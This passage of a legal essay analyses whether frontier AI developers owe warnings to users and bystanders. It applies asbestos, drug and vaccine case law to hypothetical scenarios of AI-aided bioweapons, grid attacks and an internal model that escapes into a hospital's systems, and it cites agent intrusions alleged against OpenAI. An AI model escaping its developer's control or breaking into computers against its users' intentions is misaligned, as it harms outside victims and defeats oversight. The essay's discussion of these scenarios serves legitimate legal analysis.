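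A deception claim does not require a court to decide whether an AI model is a product, because it depends on what the company told people. It is also narrower than a duty to warn, under which saying nothing is itself a violation. The state has a weaker basis for a deception claim against a company that says little about safety than against one that boasts about it, although a misleading omission can sometimes count as deception.

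The states' suits address autonomous agents as well as chatbots that upset or mislead people. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that such agents can commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests these agents. That count is closer to Scenario C than anything in the private suits, because a company can test an agent without selling it to anyone.

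### Where product liability runs out

Even if every court agreed that a chatbot on sale to the public is a product, product liability law would still not cover large parts of a frontier developer's work. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies four problem areas: storing and transmitting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), releasing them openly, giving selected parties private access, and using a model inside the company. The Restatement's definition of a product helps explain why, since it requires commercial distribution, and a company distributes nothing when a thief copies its weights or its own staff use its model.

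In Scenario A, product liability is most likely to apply if the malicious user had an ordinary account on a commercial service. A free account doesn't necessarily rule it out, since Character.AI also had a free version. If the user downloaded open weights instead, coverage may depend on who released them and why. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers resembles a commercial distributor much more than a university laboratory does.

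Scenario B works the same way if the attacker is a customer. If the attacker stole the weights, there was no sale and no label to carry a warning. A negligence claim could still concern the company's poor security or what it did after discovering the theft, when warning grid operators might have let them prepare.

Scenario C is almost entirely a negligence case. The hospital's patients could argue that the developer ran a dangerous system carelessly and told nobody when it escaped. They would have no product to point to. (Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, is a separate possibility that doesn't require one.)

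Ramakrishnan therefore wants negligence to be the main basis for liability. Negligence law can also require more than a warning. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's supreme court described a range of duties, from a warning to a stronger warning to taking the product off the market. So a developer could be negligent for releasing a model at all, even if it described the dangers frankly.

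The disadvantage for plaintiffs is that they have to prove carelessness, and the evidence is in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer had done wrong. This would help the patients in Scenario C considerably if courts adopted it, but it would help less in Scenario A, where the model may have done just what its user asked.

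### Two legislative answers

Congress could settle the question in the United States by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber as of early December 2026. Several senators from both parties again called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models on September 30, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

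The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble states that this covers AI systems and cloud-based software, so OpenAI's "software based service" argument would fail under it. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older models stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring one under the new directive.

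The directive has no separate failure-to-warn claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its instructions and warnings when deciding whether it is defective. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but there is a defense for dangers that science could not yet have discovered. Member states can restrict that defense.

European law has some of the same gaps as American law. The preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product, so a developer in Scenario A could still argue that the harm came from what the model wrote. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer is also not liable if it neither put the product on the market nor supplied it for use. This exception would cover stolen weights and probably the internal model in Scenario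 C. Patients harmed in that scenario would have to rely on each country's ordinary fault rules. In 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposal to adapt those rules to AI.

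## Must people who never use a model be warned?

Most of the people killed by an AI-assisted epidemic or blackout would never have used the model that contributed to it. In product law, these people are bystanders, a term for anyone hurt by a product they neither bought nor used. Courts were slow to let bystanders sue without proof of carelessness, because liability for defective goods had grown out of the contract of sale, and a bystander has no contract with the seller.

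### How bystanders gained the right to sue

In April 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a six-week-old Rambler station wagon near Northridge, California, when something metal dropped from under it and threw up sparks. The car swerved onto the wrong side of the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the crash and that nothing the driver did would have caused the failure.

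Waters had no part in choosing the Rambler. In 1965 the Restatement had declined to say whether strict liability protected people like her, who were neither users nor consumers, and it identified no case that had applied it to them. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, Peters (1969) held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that she could sue both the manufacturer and the dealer. If anything, he wrote, bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, because a driver in the oncoming lane has no chance to inspect the car or pick a maker with a good reputation.

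This argument applies at least as well to AI, since a hospital patient has no say in which models strangers use. But product law is still shaped by its origins in sales, and Ramakrishnan counts its special focus on consumers as one of its distortions. For example, California requires that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, which fits Scenario A badly because the victims there are not users.

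### Suing over a warning meant for someone else

*Elmore* was about a defective car, and nobody suggested that American Motors should have warned Anna Waters, the bystander, about its drive shafts. Whether a bystander can sue is a separate question from whether the company had to warn that bystander. A more recent California case shows how much the answers can differ.

Nathan Williams repaired water pipes for two public employers and spent years cutting and drilling pipe that contained asbestos. His brother Cornelius, who lived elsewhere but saw him regularly, developed mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos. A jury awarded Cornelius about $2.7 million and assigned half the responsibility to J-M Manufacturing, which had sold some of the pipe. The jurors found that the pipe was defectively designed and that J-M had not adequately warned of its risks.

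In *Williams v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc.* (2024), J-M objected that it had no means of warning people like Cornelius. The California Court of Appeal answered that nothing in the record showed the jury had blamed J-M for failing to warn Cornelius himself. It was Nathan who testified that he never saw a warning on the pipe. J-M also predicted that consumers would be "swamped with ineffectual warnings", but the court saw no reason why a label on asbestos pipe would make other warnings less effective.

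So a bystander can win a failure-to-warn claim because the company did not warn somebody else. This makes sense when the user is well-meaning, since Nathan could have protected his brother by changing his clothes after work. Warning the user doesn't help when the user is malicious. In Scenarios A and B, the attacker would only learn from a label describing the model's capabilities that it was the right tool. The victims would have to identify someone else, such as a power company's head of security, who could have protected them if the developer had given a warning.

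### The household asbestos cases

Courts have argued most about how far a company's duty extends in cases where workers carried asbestos home on their clothes. Jocelyn Farrar grew up in her grandparents' house and, as a teenager, shook out and washed her grandfather's work clothes. For six or seven months in 1968 and 1969, he insulated pipes at a building site where other men were sanding a Georgia-Pacific joint compound that contained asbestos. In 2008 she learned that she had mesothelioma. A Baltimore jury found for her, and the judgment against Georgia-Pacific was for more than $5 million.

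Maryland's highest court reversed it. In *Georgia Pacific, LLC, f/k/a Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. Farrar*, Wilner (2013) accepted that a manufacturer's duty can extend to third persons whom it should expect its product to endanger, but held that foreseeable danger was not enough by itself. He gave three reasons for finding no duty to warn Farrar:

- In 1968 there was little published evidence that dust on clothing endangered families. Federal rules on the problem came only in 1972.
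- Georgia-Pacific had no practical way to contact the families of people who worked near its product, "in an era before home computers and social media".
- A warning would not have helped. Few employers provided changing rooms or laundries, so the workers had no safe way to get rid of the dust. Farrar's grandfather already kept his work clothes in his car all week and brought them home only to be washed.

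The second reason has aged badly, as Wilner's own wording almost concedes. The third has not, and it would defeat many warnings about AI.

Three years later, the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), on somewhat different facts. In the 1970s, Johnny Kesner had spent about three nights a week at the home of his uncle, who made brake shoes containing asbestos and sometimes wore his work clothes while roughhousing with him. The court decided Kesner's case together with that of a railway worker's former wife, who, like Kesner, had died of mesothelioma. It held that employers and property owners had a duty to take reasonable care to keep asbestos from reaching workers' households.

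By then the 1972 rules were in force, so the danger was easier to foresee than in Farrar's case. Kesner's family also did not need to show that anyone should have warned him, because the employer could have provided showers, lockers and a laundry. The court distinguished *Farrar* because an employer controls what leaves its premises, unlike a manufacturer, which loses control of its product once it sells it.

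AI developers can fall on either side of that distinction. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and shut off access, so it is closer to the employer in *Kesner*. A company that publishes the weights is closer to Georgia-Pacific. Scenario C, in which an internal model breaks into a hospital, is closer still to *Kesner*. The opinion compares escaping asbestos to fires and livestock that get off an owner's land, and the model has escaped in much the same way.

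Lawyers disagree about which case is typical. In a law-firm commentary, *California's Latest Litigation Invitation*, Cutting (2017) wrote that most courts had refused to recognize a duty to households. The California court called that count a mischaracterization, because many of the refusals involved earlier exposures, product manufacturers or states that require a prior relationship between the parties. *Farrar* has endured in Maryland, where an appeals court applied it in *Estate of Schatz v. Univ. of Md., College Park* (2018) to the wife of a man who had handled the asbestos products himself.

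### The fear of a duty to warn the world

The companies in both cases argued that a duty to one outsider would soon extend to everyone. Georgia-Pacific asked whether it would also have to warn the bus driver who took a dusty worker home, the bartender who served him and the other customers in the bar. In *Kesner* the defendants named babysitters, neighbors and carpool partners, and predicted an "enormous pool of potential plaintiffs".

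Neither court thought this was a reason to exclude families. Wilner answered that household members are an identifiable class, and then ruled against Farrar on other grounds. The California court called the objection the defendants' "most forceful contention" and responded by limiting the duty to people who live with the worker. The judges admitted that this limit would leave out some people who had suffered real harm, such as a regular carpool companion, but they accepted it because household members, as a group, were the most likely to have valid claims.

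The California court held that only the cost of taking care counts against a duty, not the compensation a company would owe for ignoring it. On that view, a frontier developer whose model could hurt millions of people has no special excuse, since publishing a warning to millions costs little more than publishing one to a few hundred.

The same court was less strict seven years later. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, Corrigan considered a claim that a construction company had moved possibly infected workers to a new site, in breach of a local health order, and that one of its employees had then caught COVID-19 and passed it to his wife. Corrigan found that the harm was foreseeable and that no special relationship was necessary, because the company had allegedly created the risk itself. Even so, the court refused, for policy reasons, to recognize a duty, as Claims Journal's *California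 Supreme Court, Warning of Litigation 'Deluge,' Rejects Take-Home COVID Claims* (2023) reported. Limiting the duty to members of a worker's household had kept the asbestos claims manageable, but the same limit would not have done so for a virus that was infecting much of the state.

*Kuciemba* is a bad precedent for the victims in Scenario A, who would also be suing over an infectious disease that had spread through many people. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Judges would be more tempted to do so after a worse catastrophe. But there is a decent argument against extending *Kuciemba* to Scenario A. Thousands of employers were struggling to contain a virus that none of them had made, whereas only a few companies build frontier models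 and each can test its own before release.

### Can the company identify, reach and help the people at risk?

The two asbestos opinions suggest a practical test, under which a company should warn people who never use its product if it can identify those at risk, it can reach them, and knowing about the danger would help them. Neither opinion states the test in exactly this form, but Wilner comes close when he writes that a duty with "no practical effect would be poor public policy indeed".

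California's supreme court had used similar reasoning in *Thompson*, where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child. The court doubted that a general warning would have made the neighborhood's parents much more careful than they already were.

In Scenario B, the companies that run the power grid pass easily. A developer can find and call them. If it tells them which control systems its model can break into, they can fix the flaw or disconnect those systems from the internet. The people who depend on the grid are a harder case. A utility has their addresses, but most of them could do little with a warning that an attack is possible at some point. A hospital could test its generators, and someone who uses a ventilator at home could buy a spare battery, so warning those two groups might save lives even if warning the whole city did not.

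In Scenario C, the developer has to warn non-users only after the model escapes. Before then, it cannot tell whose computers the model might attack, and a notice to every organization with a network would be too vague to act on. Once the developer sees in its logs that the model is inside a particular hospital's systems, it can warn the hospital, which can then disconnect its machines and send ambulances elsewhere. The developer doesn't need to warn the patients as long as it warns the hospital.

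A warning to the whole world can still be useful if it tells people to do something specific. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm spreads to millions of machines. No developer could list the owners, but a public alert with instructions for blocking the worm would help anyone who followed them.

### Project Glasswing

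One warning to non-users began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

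Anthropic restricted the model to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It also reported flaws to the people who maintain the affected software. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. A full public warning would have given attackers the same information as defenders.

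The software makers met all three parts of the test: Anthropic knew who they were because their names are on the code, it could contact them, and they could repair the flaws. They also had some time, since Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water and health care. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) supported the decision to hold the model back.

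Repairs have been much slower than warnings. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, about 6%, according to the company's count as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, according to the company's update, as quoted by longform.social. Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and complained that outsiders had to take the company's word for its results.

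The count came only six weeks after the launch, so it probably understates how many of those flaws will eventually be fixed. But it shows that an expert recipient may need money and staff as well as information. Anthropic seems to have recognized this, since it gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Hardly any of the people Glasswing protects were warned, and most didn't need to be. A hospital patient is safer once someone repairs the hospital's software, whether or not she hears about it. The most useful warning for a bystander may be one given to someone else, as with Nathan Williams's pipe.

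### The public in a pandemic

In Scenario A, nearly everyone is at risk. A developer could reach most of them through the news but would have little useful to tell them. Suppose it announced that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A careful family might store some masks and food, but it could not prepare a vaccine, because nobody would know which virus to expect. Avoiding the model would not help either, because somebody else would be using it.

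A software maker can protect millions of users from a flaw with a single update, but there is no equivalent for human bodies. A public warning could even do harm, because would-be attackers could learn from it which model to try.

Under Wilner's reasoning, a court would probably find no duty to send individual warnings to the public in this scenario. The developer might still owe one to the much smaller number of people who could interrupt an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse suspicious requests, and public health agencies can watch for unusual infections. (Whether warning such experts satisfies a duty to the public is a separate question.)

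If an outbreak began, the developer might also have conversations between the attacker and the model that showed which virus he had used and how he had altered it. Doctors would need this information immediately, and it would be far more useful to them than a general warning.

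## Must a company warn of a danger that has never happened?

In most American states, a company has to warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered, whether or not they have hurt anyone yet. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet used an AI model to start an epidemic or black out a region, but in those states a developer couldn't rely on that fact alone to argue that it owes no warning.

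### What a company has to find out

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, for 33 years, starting in 1936. At the end of a day's work, he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved when it hit the lungs. He died of lung disease before his case came to trial.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury verdict for Borel's widow against six makers of asbestos insulation. Judge Wisdom wrote that a seller must warn only of dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. This limits liability, but he set a high standard for what a company should discover. He held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products, so they had to keep up with research and run tests "commensurate with the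 dangers involved" rather than wait for others to report a danger. None of the asbestos makers had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

A reassuring study doesn't show that a product is safe if the study could not have found the danger. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to appear. A test of an AI model can similarly mislead, for example if the testers spend an afternoon on a task that an attacker would work on for months.

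For a frontier developer, an expert's knowledge would include published ways to get around safeguards and dangers that rivals have reported in similar models. The duty to test would be heavy because the possible harm is large and outsiders usually can't examine a model before release.

### The state-of-the-art defense

Some dangers cannot be detected by any test available at the time. A company that failed to warn of one can raise the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that nobody could have known. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow this defense in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982).

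The plaintiffs were workers exposed to asbestos, or their survivors. The companies argued that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos endangered only people in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. Justice Pashman assumed that this was true and held that it made no difference. Strict liability depended on whether the product was safe, and asbestos without a warning was unsafe, whatever anyone knew. He admitted that the phrase "duty to warn" was misleading here, because the court was deciding who should pay rather than what the companies should have done.

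Two years after *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited that ruling to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had gray teeth because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child. Her father, a doctor, said it was Declomycin, whose maker did not warn of this side effect until December 1963. The court held that companies would generally have to warn only of dangers they knew about or could reasonably have discovered. Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". A federal court in New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos makers still could not defend themselves by arguing that the danger had been unknowable.

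Schreiber also made the defense harder to use. Because the company is the expert and often does the testing itself, it has to prove in a strict-liability case that the information was not reasonably available. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients can be enough to require a warning before anyone has proved that the product causes the harm. Feldman's expert testified that the company should have begun investigating in 1956, when a study found that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A trial in which amateurs use a model to plan a biological attack is comparable to the mouse study, because it hurts nobody but its result can give a careful company reason to look further.

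The California Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), a suit by an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard. The court let the companies present evidence that the danger was unknowable, but it kept strict liability distinct from negligence. Under strict liability, a company that reasonably trusted its own tests can still lose if the best prevailing science recognized the danger.

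In *Tarasoff*, Justice Mosk had wanted to hold therapists liable only for threats they had actually recognized, but here he favored broader liability. He objected that the majority was letting negligence back into a doctrine that should focus on the product, and he doubted that the remaining difference between the two would matter much in practice.

Massachusetts had relied partly on *Beshada* for its rule, which presumed that a manufacturer knew every risk. Its highest court abandoned that rule in 1998, in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a case about silicone breast implants. Vassallo had already won on negligence, so the judges did not need to reconsider the rule, but they noted that theirs was one of very few states still judging warnings by hindsight. A company there now has to warn only of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing could have revealed. Failing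 to test is not a separate ground for liability, so the plaintiff has to show that the test would have revealed something useful.

### Should ignorance be an excuse?

Pashman argued that holding the company liable was fair because neither it nor the worker could have prevented the injury, but the company had profited from the product. The company could also insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. The California majority answered that strict liability was never meant to turn a manufacturer into an insurer. If every product without a warning were defective, anyone hurt by one would win automatically.

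This is partly a disagreement about what tort law is for. If its main purpose is to compensate victims, the company's ignorance doesn't matter, but if it is to make people meet a standard, the standard has to be one they could have met. The argument about spreading costs is also weaker for the worst AI harms than for asbestos, because an epidemic could cost more than any developer or its insurers could pay.

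The Massachusetts court objected to *Beshada* on the ground that liability can't induce a company to warn of something it has no way of knowing. Pashman had anticipated this objection. He argued that what scientists can know at a given time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on safety research, and that a company shouldn't escape liability because its own neglect left the danger undiscovered.

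That point is stronger for AI than it was for asbestos. University doctors could study insulation workers without the manufacturers' help, but before a frontier model's release, almost everything known about its dangers comes from the developer or from testers it has let in. If the developer does little testing, the state of the art for that model is close to nothing. But California's court had warned in an earlier case about prescription drugs that liability for unknowable dangers would discourage companies from developing better products. *Feldman* seems a sensible compromise for AI, because a developer can prove that it tested seriously, and will find it difficult to show that a danger was undiscoverable if it didn't.

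Each side also accuses the other of asking too much of juries. Pashman thought that jurors could not sensibly decide what scientists might have discovered in, say, 1940, and that experts would only speculate about it. Defenders of the majority rule worry that jurors who know a harm occurred will think it was obvious beforehand. There is good evidence for this bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% said yes, while 57% of those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed said it should have. The majority rule doesn't remove this bias, because jurors still judge after the harm, but it at least lets the company show them what the evidence was beforehand.

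### The European version

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes what European lawyers call the development-risk defense. Under Article 11, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. As in New Jersey, the company bears the burden of proof. The relevant period also includes any time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that hosts its own model could not rely only on the scientific and technical knowledge available at launch.

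In 1997, the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defense under the old directive. It held that the most advanced knowledge counts, even if nobody in the industry uses it, but only if it was accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's adviser described a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. By that standard, a rival's unpublished test results would not count against a developer, though the developer's own results would.

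Article 18 lets member states remove the defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the old rules, and Spain did so for food and medicines. States can keep existing measures, but new ones must cover specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A government that wanted to remove the defense for frontier models would therefore have to justify treating them differently from other software, most obviously by pointing to their potential for catastrophe.

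### How exactly must a company foresee the harm?

In November 1958, workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and suffered severe burns. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because burns were a foreseeable kind of harm to a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

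A company may escape liability if it could not have foreseen the kind of harm it caused, as in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and a wharf burned down. On the evidence at that trial, the ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, found them not liable for the fire. American courts generally also ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

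Whether a company had to warn depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. When a Massachusetts town sued Monsanto over toxic chemicals called PCBs in building caulk, a federal appeals court described the harm narrowly. According to the law firm Nutter, the court held that nobody could reasonably have foreseen in 1969 that PCBs would evaporate from caulk at levels that called for a cleanup. The town would have had a better chance if the court had asked whether PCBs can harm people.

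Consider three descriptions of Scenario A, in which a malicious user makes a biological weapon with a model's help:

- "An AI disaster." Every frontier developer has foreseen this, but only because it covers almost anything. A warning in these terms tells nobody what to do. It could even protect a careless company, since, as the California Supreme Court pointed out, manufacturers could escape liability with overly broad warnings if any warning were enough.
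- "Help with a pathogen." This is closer, though it still ranges from a biology student's homework to a weapon. It becomes useful with a little more detail, such as "gives people without laboratory training practical help in making a virus that spreads between humans".
- "This model, this failure." No developer could predict which person would make which virus on which date, and under *Hughes* it wouldn't have to.

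A reasonable rule would count a description as specific enough if the developer could have tested for the danger and somebody could have acted on a warning. The expanded version of the second description passes because the developer can run trials with amateurs and a DNA supplier can tighten its screening.

Scenario C, in which an internal model breaks into a hospital's computers, looks harder because the model chose the path itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can protect the people behind it, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent on which liability depends. Autonomy should protect them much less if courts follow *Hughes*. The developer may have had no idea that the model would pick a hospital or exploit a particular flaw. But once AI agents have broken into outside computers even a few times, as in the Hugging Face incident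 that several states cite against OpenAI, intrusion is a foreseeable kind of harm.

### Safety documents as evidence

Some of the best evidence against Lederle Laboratories, which made Declomycin, came from the company itself. In November 1962 it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration proposing a warning about tooth discoloration on all its tetracyclines. The agency replied a few months later that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular, and the company kept selling that drug without the warning for most of 1963. Years later, one of its managers wrote to Dr. Feldman that by the time of the 1962 letter the company had "unquestionably demonstrated" the link. The 1962 letter showed what Lederle knew, and sending it did not excuse the company's failure to warn doctors. The New Jersey Supreme Court found the evidence of knowledge overwhelming and ordered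 a new trial.

Frontier developers write down much more than Lederle did. Many have a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities in advance and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model acquires them. They also publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and the company's tests of it. A framework that mentions biological weapons shows that the company had thought of that danger, but not that any particular model posed it. A plaintiff would look for evidence of that in the system card and the internal test results behind it.

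Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the model significantly helping people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. It judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold, which concerned help for much more capable groups, such as state weapons programs.

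If a later model injured someone after May 2025, Anthropic could hardly claim that this general kind of harm was unforeseeable. Other frontier developers would also have trouble claiming this, because the law expects them to know what experts in their field have published.

The finding about the higher threshold would help Anthropic less than one might expect. The company chose its thresholds to decide when to strengthen safeguards, and a model below a threshold can still pose a danger that people should hear about. In an earlier case that the Fifth Circuit relied on, about one person in a million caught polio from a vaccine. The manufacturer considered the risk too small to mention, but the court required a warning because the harm was so grave. An honest negative result is still good evidence in a negligence suit, but as with the shipyard survey, jurors would want to know whether the test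 could have found the danger if it was there.

A company's documents also bear on how much care it should have taken. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what a reasonable company would do. It cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat operator that had no working radio receivers. Most tugs had none, but the court held that common practice was no excuse when the precaution was so cheap. A developer therefore could not justify its silence by showing that its rivals were silent too. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts also examine the safeguards built into the system as evidence of care. Safeguards can also show which dangers a company expected, since a company that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents must have considered that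 danger.

Even a secret can become evidence. A plaintiff who obtained Anthropic's files on the unfixed flaws in Project Glasswing could use the company's own published hashes to show what it knew in April 2026. (All this may tempt companies not to look for dangers at all, although the duty to test limits how much they could gain.)

### A tiny chance of an enormous harm

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model could help someone cause an epidemic. The company puts the chance of this happening at one in 100,000 a year and expects that such an epidemic would kill a million people. These numbers are invented, but they imply ten expected deaths a year.

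Suppose briefing DNA suppliers and health agencies would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of an epidemic by a twentieth. That would save half a life a year on average. At $10 million per life, in the range American regulators use, the benefit is $5 million a year, so the company should give the briefing.

This is a version of the test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability. (The more exact comparison is with the harm that the precaution would prevent, which is why only a twentieth of the deaths count here.)

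The result depends almost entirely on the first number. If the chance is one in ten million, the briefing is worth only $50,000 a year and the company can skip it. The break-even point is one in 250,000, and no existing test can show which side of that a developer's model is on. Scientists could count polio cases among millions of vaccine doses, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Expert opinion is a poor substitute because the experts disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for forecasters with strong track records. Federal judges can exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on a reliable method, so they might not let a jury hear an estimate based mostly on intuition.

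A plaintiff's lawyer could also justify almost any warning by imagining a large enough disaster. If the epidemic would kill all eight billion people, the same $2 million briefing would be worthwhile even if the chance were one in two billion a year. People who received warnings about every such possibility would soon stop reading them.

Courts can often decide without doing this calculation. The fire in Sydney Harbour led to a second case, *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. This time the evidence showed that the ship's engineer should have recognized a small but real risk of fire. The judges held the operators liable because stopping the leak would have been easy and there was no good reason to let it continue. A developer that has a worrying test result and only a few DNA suppliers to warn is in much the same position as the engineer.

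## Can a warning to experts or officials stand in for a warning to the public?

A developer that briefs only DNA suppliers and health agencies about a dangerous model has not warned the people who might catch a disease made with the model's help. Drug law has a well-developed rule on when a company may warn an expert instead of the person at risk, and courts have worked out similar rules for industrial materials.

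### The learned-intermediary rule

A company that sells a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by telling the prescribing doctor about the risks. The rule's name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case in which the drug chloroquine had damaged a patient's eyesight. A federal appeals court called the doctor "a learned intermediary" between the patient and the manufacturer. Sterling still lost because it had not done enough to warn doctors.

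Most states follow the rule, and section 6(d) of the product liability Restatement applies it to prescription drugs and medical devices. The maker must give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows or has reason to know that they are not in that position, it must warn the patient.

Courts justify the rule mainly by what a doctor knows and can do. She may know, for example, that a patient has weak kidneys or already takes a medicine that reacts badly with the new one. She can weigh the drug's risks against those of the untreated illness, whereas a leaflet listing forty side effects might frighten a patient away from a drug he needs. He also cannot lawfully get the drug without her prescription. Because she has her own legal duty to obtain his informed consent, he should hear about the serious risks from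 her.

### Vaccination clinics and advertisements

In 1963 Glynn Davis took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, and became paralyzed. The Fifth Circuit relied on his case, which involved a one-in-a-million risk, in *Borel*. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit held that Wyeth could not rely on the learned-intermediary rule because the clinic vaccinated anyone who came, without a doctor weighing the risks for each person. Wyeth had to warn the recipients or make sure somebody else did, for example with posters or a form to sign. The court estimated that an adult like Davis was about as likely to catch polio naturally as from the vaccine, so he could reasonably have refused it.

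In 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes the same kind of vaccine. She too was paralyzed. Wyeth had supplied the vaccine through the state health department, and the nurse had read its leaflet but did not pass the warning on to Anita's mother. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for the family. Trained people and public officials had received the warning, but none of them had judged whether Anita should take the vaccine.

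The New Jersey Supreme Court made a different exception in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), holding that a company that markets a prescription drug directly to patients cannot claim that it only has to warn their doctors. The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. Wyeth advertised it to women on television and in magazines such as *Cosmopolitan*, and the plaintiffs said the advertisements never mentioned the pain and scarring that removal could cause. Few other states have adopted this exception, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to in 2012.

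The reasoning in *Perez* is still a problem for AI companies. They advertise to the public and can show a message to everyone who opens their apps, so they can hardly argue that they can reach only experts. But this reasoning helps users much more than it helps the strangers in Scenarios A and B.

### Expert buyers and dangerous parts

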